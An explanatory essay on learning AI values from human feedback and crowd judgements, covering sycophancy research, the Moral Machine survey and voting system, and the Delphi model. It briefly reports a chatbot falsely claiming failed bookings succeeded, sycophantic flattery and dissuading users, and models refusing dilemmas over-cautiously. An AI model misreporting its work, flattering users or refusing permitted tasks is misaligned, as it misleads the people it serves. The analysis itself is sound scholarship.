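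Some users do notice sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. People described pitching deliberately bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, or putting the same question to a rival product. Many found the praise merely irritating, but one user with health anxiety said the chatbot's compliance made the anxiety worse. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirming answers and said these helped.

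Noshin and colleagues infer that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided. The posts aren't enough to show this, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to flattery. People who write that a chatbot comforted them are also only reporting how they felt at the time, and Cheng and colleagues' participants liked what they were told too. But comforting someone doesn't require sycophancy. A chatbot can tell a grieving person that their anger is understandable without agreeing that their sister caused the death.

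### Ratings alongside other signals

Williams and colleagues oppose optimising for user feedback, though they expect companies to keep doing so because it is profitable. The other experiments support a narrower conclusion, since ratings also contain useful information that a developer would lose by discarding them all. Rewards learned from preferences favoured the truth on most of the factual prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and much of the validation that raters preferred in the Meta study was deserved.

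Developers can improve the ratings by changing whom they ask and what they ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative group of raters and checking before training whether the data rewards agreement with false claims. Developers could then give less weight to comparisons that do. Cheng and colleagues want developers to optimise for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. Developers could start by asking some users again after a month, although this would still miss users who had stopped using the chatbot or had never discovered that its advice was bad.

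Checking the facts would have helped in the booking task, where the tool's record showed that every booking had failed and a developer could have rejected any claim of success. It would not have caught the chatbot that talked people out of their trips, because that chatbot made no false claim about a booking. To object to its advice, the developer would need a view about when a chatbot may discourage people from doing what they asked for help with, and could not get that view from the booking record or the user's rating.

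## The Moral Machine: a worldwide survey used as values data

To decide what a machine ought to do, a developer can ask the public directly instead of inferring the answer from what people like. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried this on a very large scale with the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and every option kills somebody. The project began as an opinion survey, but some of its members soon helped build a system that would use the answers to make the car's decision.

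### How the website worked

Each dilemma had two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Either way, one group of one to five characters died and another survived. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

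Each session presented visitors with 13 dilemmas. Software drew the characters from a cast of 20, which included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma was entirely random. The other 12 included two dilemmas for each of six traits: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. In each of these 12, the software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

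This design allows about 26 million different dilemmas, so hardly any two visitors saw the same one. Awad and colleagues separated the influence of the nine factors with a standard statistical method called conjoint analysis. Because the software varied the other factors at random, they roughly balance out over millions of dilemmas, and the effect of age, for example, is simply

P(a group survives, if it is young) − P(a group survives, if it is old)

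An effect of 1 would mean that visitors always spared the young, and 0 would mean that age made no difference on average. An effect of 0 could also occur if two equally large groups of visitors held opposite views.

### What visitors chose

By December 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49. Since one group always survives, visitors must have spared the younger group in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old. The effects of species and number were larger.

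Visitors also had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, Awad and colleagues described the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course as too weak to be fully relevant to policy. In a separate analysis, they compared each character with an ordinary adult. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult, while a criminal was less likely to be spared than a dog.

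The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French links. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and a strong one for sparing women. These comparisons are relative, because the researchers first put all nine effects on a common scale. A difference between countries on a weak preference, such as staying on course, therefore influenced the clusters as much as a difference on a strong one.

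Some of the variation followed local conditions. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and visitors from countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If they are right, a car that learned from these answers would favour high-status pedestrians most in the countries with the greatest inequality.

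### From choices to weights

The nine effects are averages over many dilemmas, but a car would have to weigh several traits at once in a single dilemma. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to infer how visitors weigh them. The model breaks each character into features, so a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. Each visitor has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves. The Bradley-Terry formula, also used in reward models, converts the difference between the two outcomes' values into the probability that the visitor tells the car to swerve. A researcher can then look up the weight for "doctor" to see how much a visitor's choices favoured doctors.

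Thirteen answers are too few to estimate all these weights reliably for one person. The researchers therefore assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, vary around a shared average, which they call the group's norm. The model also learns which weights are correlated. People who put a high value on infants probably do the same for pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. For example, the researchers inferred a Danish norm from the 1,287 answers of 99 people.

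The model was tested on answers from 10,000 visitors, using eight of each person's answers for training and the remaining five for prediction. Predictions improved as the number of people in the training data rose from 4 to 128. A version that treated each person in isolation did not improve, so other people's answers help to predict an individual's. In a separate sample from the United States, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predictions were less certain.

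A weight can predict a choice without showing the reason for it. One visitor might spare doctors because they save lives, and another because doctors are respectable. Both would have the same weight for doctors, but they might disagree about whether to spare a doctor who retired ten years ago. The model can't predict this disagreement because no dilemma on the website included a retired doctor.

### A vote among models of voters

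Richard Kim and colleagues did not discuss how to combine everybody's weights into one decision, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues had already proposed a method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They note that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that a programmer could write down. They argue that a machine can still make ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions, which means using a fixed rule to turn many people's judgements into one decision.

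Their system has four steps. The first is to collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers used 18,254,285 of these from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. The second is to fit a model of each visitor. An outcome x is a list of 23 numbers that describe who is affected and how, and each visitor has a list of weights, β. The visitor's score for an outcome is β·x (every number multiplied by its weight, then added up) plus some random variation. This gives

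P(visitor prefers x to y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first score pulls ahead.

In the third step, the developer averages everybody's weights into one set. This is done in advance because there would be too little time to run 1.3 million models before a crash. In the last step, the car uses the average weights to calculate a score for each possible outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest score. It would do so only if it could not technically avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

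Suppose the car will kill two elderly pedestrians if it stays on course, and a child in the back seat if it swerves into a wall. The table gives invented weights for three voters, based only on the victims' ages. All the weights are negative because every death makes an outcome worse.

| | Weight per elderly death | Weight per child's death | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Chance of preferring to swerve |
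|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.6 | 79% |
| Omar | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −1.3 | 76% |
| Petra | −0.5 | −3.1 | −1.0 | −3.1 | 2% |
| Average weights | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 42% |

The car uses the bottom row, so it stays on course and kills the two pedestrians. But two of the three voters would probably have told it to swerve, and the average of their three probabilities is 52%. The summary differs because Petra's weight for a child is so large. In a model like this, people whose choices are more predictable get larger weights, so someone who spares the child every time has more influence on the average than someone who finds the choice difficult and sometimes changes their mind.

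Conflicts like this seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a vote among a sample of the individual models. The vote used the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when the car had two options, and 95.1% when it had ten. The summary therefore matches the models closely, but this test did not check how well the models represent the people. The researchers acknowledge that they could not find out what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together.

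The individual models may be unreliable because each visitor supplied only about 14 comparisons on average, and many different sets of 23 weights would fit 14 answers equally well. In one simulation with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the system picked the winner implied by the voters' true weights in only 74.6% of cases. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, but they expect averaging to cancel much of the error. They also point to Richard Kim and colleagues' method of pooling information as an improvement. Averaging should cancel random errors, but it would not remove errors caused by a misunderstanding that most visitors shared.

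### What the guarantees cover

The researchers prove two theorems about the final step. The first shows that the car's choice of voting rule hardly matters. The outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in a voter's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

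The second theorem concerns stability. Suppose the car has five options and the best is to steer into a hedge. If one of the other four turns out to be impossible, the car should still choose the hedge. Under some voting rules, including the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when they apply the Borda count to their summary model. They want this property because a car without it could make glaringly inconsistent choices.

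Both results depend on the summary, which treats everyone's judgements as if they varied randomly around a single set of weights. The system has averaged away the disagreement between Lina, Omar and Petra by that stage, so it is not very surprising that different voting rules give the same answer. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately, but their theory of aggregation would no longer apply. The theorems require only that the preferences have a certain mathematical form, so they would also hold if every voter wanted the car to spare the rich.

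Some of the same researchers also tried the method on the distribution of donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees of the charity 412 Food Rescue. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The voters also knew far more about food donations than a typical visitor to the Moral Machine knows about car crashes, which makes this a more promising use of the method.

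### Who answered, and about what

People chose for themselves whether to take part in the Moral Machine. Most of those who completed the optional demographic survey were men (only 27% were women), had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". They reweighted the American answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education. This did not change the direction or order of the effects, except for the very weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting cannot correct for differences that a census does not record, such as an interest in driverless cars or in puzzles about death.

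People in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data is reliable. The patterns are good evidence that people were not clicking at random, though they don't show that the site's visitors from each country represent its population.

The uneven numbers of respondents per country matter more for the voting system than for the survey, because Awad and colleagues calculated separate results for each country while Noothigattu and colleagues averaged over all visitors. In the survey's data, one country had 448,125 respondents and another had only 101. An average over individuals would give the first country more than 4,000 times as much influence as the second, largely because more of its people visited the website.

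In the dilemmas, the car also knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. A real car would have to estimate, and might face a choice between a 5% risk of killing a cyclist and a 60% risk of breaking a passenger's leg. The survey did not measure how visitors would compare the two. A developer could multiply each weight by the probability of death, but that would be the developer's own theory of how to treat risk. Awad and colleagues call their assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable, and Noothigattu and colleagues list the missing probabilities and degrees of harm among their system's limitations.

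### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine had no button for saying that a person's age or gender should not matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of adding this option. In the first study, 2,352 people from the United States and Britain answered general questions about how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which of two groups the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also say that the car should treat both groups equally.

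When people had to choose, 87.7% wanted the car to save women rather than men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. In a forced choice, somebody who thinks gender is irrelevant still has to pick an answer, and a faint inclination to save women is enough to decide it. If nearly everybody shares that inclination, it will look like a strong preference.

The option to "treat equally" may have been attractive partly because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), although 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred to allow a car on the road that considered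 only the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered who the people were.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when the wording changed, and that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately. They also argued that anyone who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions of visitors had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

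They then published results from a part of the website that let visitors choose equality. After their 13 decisions, visitors could move nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common position was equality for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, but not for species, number of lives, age or lawful crossing. The slider positions generally agreed with the decisions, except on social status. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but moved the slider to equality, and Awad and colleagues accept that people "would likely be unhappy if this bias was actually acted upon".

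The sliders started at an estimate based on the visitor's own decisions rather than at the midpoint, which may have discouraged people from moving them all the way to equality. Even so, the most common slider position agrees with the majority of Bigman and Gray's participants on gender, fitness and status. The main remaining disagreement is about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment and most Moral Machine visitors apparently did not. The two groups were made up of different kinds of people and were asked different questions, so this evidence can't settle what the public thinks about saving children first.

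It is also unclear what a car that treats people equally would do. It might toss a coin, always stay on course, or save the larger group because every life counts the same. Paulo and Bigman make a similar point and propose replacing "equality" with "impartiality". A majority preference for equal treatment therefore rules out some designs but leaves several others possible.

### Rules from a committee, and omissions by the designers

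Germany had already taken a different approach. Its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The commission's 14 members, led by a former constitutional judge, included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. Rule 9 of its report strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, derives the rule from the principle that human dignity is inviolable, without appealing to what most people would prefer.

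The commission and the Moral Machine's visitors agree that a car should put human life before animal life. The commission is more cautious than the visitors about saving the greater number. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In the dilemma with the child in the back seat, a car that ignored age and minimised deaths would swerve, whereas the car with the average weights stayed on course. The commission also doubts that anyone can program a choice between human lives in a way that is ethically beyond question.

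Awad and colleagues say that Germany's ban on distinctions by age clashes with their visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. They do not conclude that Germany should change the rule, but they warn that a government with such a rule will have to explain it and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the rule may be more popular than this warning implies, at least until such an accident happens.

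The designers of the Moral Machine also made ethical decisions when they chose which traits to test. They included gender, body size and social status, but left out race, religion and disability. Bigman and Gray argue that if visitors had been forced to choose between black and white people, the answers might well have revealed a racial bias, yet hardly anybody would have taken this as a reason to build racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to the traits the survey did include.

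The philosophers Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that leaving out race was itself an ethical choice, which makes the results "neither culturally accurate nor ethically grounded". In their view, the results are inaccurate because the weights omit a widespread prejudice, and ungrounded because they leave the other preferences unexamined. The first objection seems too harsh, since a survey can describe some of a culture's preferences accurately without covering all of them. The second is a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights in a car. If the designers were right to exclude race whatever visitors thought, they need a reason to let visitors decide about homelessness.

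Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives and dies. They hope to add ethical and legal principles to the system and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. If Rule 9 were one of those principles, it would remove most of what the system learned from the Moral Machine, because the 20 character types differ mainly in age, gender, fitness and status.

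### Measuring opinion and making policy

Awad and colleagues can answer many of these objections by saying that they measured opinion and did not prescribe policy. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Their reason for studying those preferences is practical. If people reject the rules that cars follow, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, however good the ethicists' arguments are. A survey is a sensible way to find out which rules people would accept, even if the preferences it uncovers are indefensible.

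The project's claims were not always so restrained. The same article looks forward to making machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what it believes to be right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) contrasts Edmond Awad's statement that the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive with the voting-system paper, which he, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan had helped to write. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose, explaining that the website's original aim was to understand how people decide, and that they realised the data could also "automate decisions".

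Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) distinguish between the two uses in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that Richard Kim and colleagues only describe how people judge, but object that the name "Moral Machine" blurs the difference between what people think and what is right. They suggest that "Opinions about a Machine" would have been more accurate.

### Comparing language models with the visitors

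Researchers have since also used the dilemmas to compare language models' answers with people's. *SimBench* (2025) uses them to test how well models can predict human behaviour. The model receives a written dilemma and an instruction to imagine that it is a user of the Moral Machine website, and the researchers have data on the real answers by country. The survey is a suitable standard for this test because the aim is to predict what people chose. A model that correctly predicts a preference for executives over homeless people does well on the test, whether or not it would show the same preference in its own answers.

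*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the models' preferences with the human ones and finds that larger models' preferences are closer. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in a model's size reduces the remaining gap by about the same proportion. This is not clearly moral progress, because a model could get closer to the visitors by learning to value more lives over fewer or the fit over the unfit. A model that followed the German commission by ignoring age would score worse than one that favoured the young. The survey's results have also been public since 2018, so some of the larger models may have been trained on text about them.

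A researcher would need to know the right answers to use the dilemmas as a test of ethics. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* questions the use of the dilemmas as benchmarks for this reason. The visitors' majority view cannot supply those answers if, as Awad and colleagues say, it was never meant to settle policy.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares the visitors' choices with those of models the researchers trained to have particular moral preferences. In early tests, the models often refused to engage with the dilemmas because of their safety training. The Moral Machine recorded only choices between two outcomes, so its data cannot show how many people would also have preferred not to choose.

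## Delphi: a model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online on 14 October 2021. Unlike the Moral Machine, which covered a single kind of emergency, the model dealt with everyday life. Visitors could type in almost any action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and receive a short verdict, in this case "It's bad".

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) gives two reasons for teaching Delphi with examples instead of rules. The first is that AI systems of the time could not apply abstract principles to cases where the principles conflict. For instance, someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying to follow the rule against hurting people. The second is that there is no general agreement on the principles, so scientists who chose some would be imposing their own values.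 Jiang and colleagues hoped to avoid both problems by training Delphi on ordinary people's judgements.

### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples that pair a situation with a judgement. The researchers assembled it from five existing datasets and kept the crowdworkers' judgements as they were.

| Dataset | Source of the situations | What the crowdworkers did | Examples |
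|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories | Wrote rules of thumb about each situation | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Rules from Social Chemistry | Wrote stories with one moral and one immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Titles of Reddit posts | Chose the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites | Rated how offensive each post was | 28,242 |
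| ETHICS (short scenarios only) | Crowdworkers | Wrote and labelled clear-cut cases | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples. One of the two Reddit forums it draws on is r/AmITheAsshole, which is also the source of the Scruples titles and, indirectly, of many of the Moral Stories.

Many of the 1.7 million examples are rewordings of others. Moral Stories has 12,000 stories with two actions each, and the researchers phrased every action in six ways, which gives 144,000 examples. The examples from Social Chemistry all come from about 292,000 rules of thumb. The Norm Bank therefore probably draws on fewer than half a million separate human judgements.

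### From a post to a verdict

One situation in Social Chemistry reads "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans", which was probably the title of a Reddit post. A crowdworker wrote a rule of thumb for it, which the dataset divides into an action ("change plans if there's a good reason") and a judgement ("it's okay"). Another label records whether the action is good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual).

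Jiang and colleagues turned this rule into four training examples. One gives only the action, and another asks "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" The other two add the original situation, one of them as a rather garbled question that ends with the poster's anger. The correct answer to all four is "It's okay". Software also varied the grammar so that Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike.

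The person who wrote the post was angry that somebody had changed plans. The crowdworker's rule is about when people may change plans, not whether the anger was reasonable. The crowdworker therefore decided both which moral question the post raised and how to answer it, without the poster's input.

The rules also supplied examples for a yes/no format, in which Delphi agrees or disagrees with a moral claim. Software reversed the judgement in each rule to create a false claim. For example, the answer to "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is "Yes, it's ok", and the answer to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is "No, it's ok". In a third format, based on Scruples, Delphi chooses the more acceptable of two actions.

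Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained T5 further on questions about everyday common sense, and about 72 hours of training on the Norm Bank turned that version into Delphi. This training made "It's okay" a more probable answer to the questions about changing plans, just as imitation training would make a chatbot more likely to reproduce Ana's story about her weekend. Delphi was meant to answer well even in cases that no crowdworker had judged. For example, it answered "It's okay" to "skipping work when you are sick" and "It's bad" to "skipping work when you pretend to be sick".

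### What the 2021 scores measured

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was correct on 92.8% of examples held back from training. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with 30 worked examples in its prompt. These systems are now obsolete, but interpreting the result still depends on how the researchers measured accuracy.

Delphi's 92.8% score matches the average of two acceptance rates from human raters. Three crowdworkers checked each answer in a sample, and the majority accepted 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes/no answers. The score therefore shows that one group of crowdworkers found the answers of a model trained on another group's judgements plausible, and a prejudice shared by both groups would not lower it.

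An automatic test compared Delphi's free-form answers with the original labels. Delphi scored 93.5% when "good" and "discretionary" counted as the same answer, and 80.4% when they counted as different. The researchers merged the two because the boundary between them is often unclear, but that boundary matters to anyone who wants to know whether an act is praiseworthy or just a matter of personal choice.

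A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% after training on all of it. Either the original language model already contained much of the relevant knowledge, or a few simple patterns are enough to predict most of the labels. Both explanations fit GPT-3's large improvement after it saw 30 examples. That improvement casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-3 scored low without examples because it lacked moral knowledge. Some of the gap probably came from GPT-3 not knowing how the dataset's labels worked.

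### Changed contexts and mistakes

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether Delphi could adjust its verdict when the circumstances changed. They wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, many differing by only a few words. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It objected to mowing the lawn late at night, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It gave the right verdict in 88.7% of the 259 cases, while GPT-3 reached 75.4% at best and tended to keep its first verdict when the researchers added details.

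This was impressive for a model that received no explicit rules. But the researchers had chosen these situations themselves, and other small changes produced verdicts that hardly anyone would defend.

| Type of mistake | Query | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant numbers | Practising drums at 12:15 pm | Okay |
| | Practising drums at 12:30 pm | Rude |
| Rewording | Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel |
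| | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Pleasant-sounding purposes | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |
| Unfamiliar customs | Eating with your left hand in India | Normal |
| Idioms | Telling someone to "break a leg" | Rude |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a harmless phrase can reverse Delphi's verdict when the phrase usually accompanies good actions. Creating jobs normally counts in an action's favour. People know that it cannot outweigh genocide, but crowdworkers describing everyday life had little reason to say so. Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

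To test Delphi for social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. The researchers infer that Delphi had learned to distinguish the world as it is from the world as it ought to be. They may be right, but "have the right" can mean either a legal right or a moral one, so some of Delphi's disagreements may have been correct about countries such as North Korea.

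### What the public found, and what the developers changed

Visitors to the website soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it seemed fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also output "reasonable" for spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, "okay" for $15,000 or $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion.

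These visitors found faults that Delphi already had, since nothing they typed changed the model at that stage. A test set drawn from the Norm Bank was unlikely to reveal these faults because it contained the same kinds of situations as the training data, whereas visitors typed whatever they thought might break the system.

The developers responded within days by adding a disclaimer, and soon afterwards they required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything. They also updated the software to block racist and sexist verdicts and removed the format that compared two actions. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that the answer to "Aborting a baby" changed from "It's murder" in an early version to "It's acceptable" in version 1.0.4. Both answers take a side on a question that deeply divides Americans.

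Later, visitors' questions did become training data. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of them, many about gender, race or other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. At least three people judged each question, and the researchers kept their different answers instead of reducing them to one. The new model, Delphi+, disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements, about half the original rate, though its error rate for religious groups rose from 0.2% to 0.4%.

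Organic users showed where the model failed, the researchers decided which failures mattered, and crowdworkers supplied the answers. Trolls could therefore influence which questions were chosen but not how they were answered. The researchers call this an approximation of a "top-down" correction because they chose the questions with social justice in mind, even though crowdworkers answered them.

### Whose judgements Delphi learned

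Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published a detailed critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, within weeks of the release. Among other criticisms, they found no evidence for the claim in the first version of the Delphi paper that the Norm Bank represented diverse judgements "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". The available information suggested that the annotators were mostly white and North American, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

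Fraser and colleagues collected the crowdworkers' demographics. Of the workers behind Social Chemistry, 89% were white, 66% were under 40 and 80% had at least some college education. For Moral Stories, 77% were white, 56% were under 40 and 89% had at least some college education. Annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus had an average age of 36, and 82% were white. The ETHICS and Scruples papers did not report their workers' demographics.

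Demographics are only a rough guide to moral opinions, as Talat and colleagues acknowledge. Fraser and colleagues therefore examined Delphi's opinions directly, using items adapted from three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They reworded the items in several ways because Delphi was sensitive to wording. For example, they tested the view that religion makes an action right with both "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition" and the same sentence with "right" in place of "wrong". Delphi earned a point for each answer consistent with this view and half a point for a neutral answer.

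Its answers gave more weight to individual autonomy than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. The third questionnaire measures utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally but with none that allowed harming some people for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that its morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the group that provided most of the annotations.

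The resemblance suggests that the annotators influenced Delphi's answers, but does not prove it. Nobody recorded the annotators' politics, so calling them "liberal" relies on other studies of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The underlying language model was also trained on a great deal of internet text before it was trained on the Norm Bank, and Fraser and colleagues tested version 1.0.4, which the developers had already altered. A better test would be to train the same model on judgements from a different population, such as retired people in Kerala, and see whether its answers moved towards theirs.

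Delphi's verdicts on stories were also less coherent than its answers to the questionnaires. People who base their morality on autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog, but Delphi condemned the acts in all five stories of this kind. It also approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it killed one worker instead of five, although it had rejected harming people for the greater good in every questionnaire item and in eight similar stories.

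Another set of 16 stories described behaviour that was odd but not immoral. Delphi labelled 11 of them wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Talat and colleagues had already noticed this confusion in Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is "bad" if you are allergic to soy. The Norm Bank uses the same few phrases for cruelty, bad manners and imprudence, which makes it hard for a model to learn the difference. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad approach by citing psychologists who doubt that there is a clear line between moral and conventional norms, but most people can still distinguish clear cases, such as murder and an odd choice of food.

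### What averaging removes

Talat and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly representative sample of annotators would be the wrong basis for a model like Delphi, because this approach treats the average judgement as the correct one.

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call an action okay and 40 call it wrong. A well-trained model would give "okay" a probability of about 0.6 and "wrong" about 0.4, so its probabilities would reflect the disagreement. But if it outputs only the likelier answer, it will tell everyone who asks "It's okay", just as it would if the split had been 99 to 1. Fraser and colleagues similarly attribute the lack of diversity in Delphi's answers, compared with its annotators' views, to aggregation.

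A developer could fix part of this by showing the percentages, and Jiang and colleagues suggest such "distributional" answers for future work. Fraser and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. If 70% of annotators approve of an action and 30% do not, a machine that has to choose still needs a basis for following the 70%.

Talat and colleagues compare Delphi with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check with a scale. They call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, and give the example of hostility to Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe.

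Jiang and colleagues reply with a similar comparison, to people guessing the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that pooling many judgements may bring us closer to objective moral truths if there are any, and still describes the morality that people have constructed if there are none. They do not choose between these views. However, as with the Moral Machine's weights, averaging does not remove mistakes that most people share. If the jar has a false bottom, nearly everyone will guess too high. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers share prejudices, and the comparison gives no reason to trust the pooled judgements those prejudices affect, which are the ones that most need defending.

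Another objection is that moral views change over time. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against what most of their contemporaries believed. Talat and colleagues therefore regard ethics as a continuing debate, and describe a model that turns existing judgements into verdicts as "populism without democracy". Developers can retrain a model as opinion changes, and Jiang and colleagues say they should, but the model would still lag behind the debate. The danger is in using its verdicts to end a debate, because someone who disagrees cannot ask Delphi for its reasons or persuade it that it is wrong.

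### Describing or prescribing

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as purely descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an action without endorsing their judgement. Talat and colleagues reply that a system cannot make moral judgements without being normative, because calling an action wrong means telling people not to do it.

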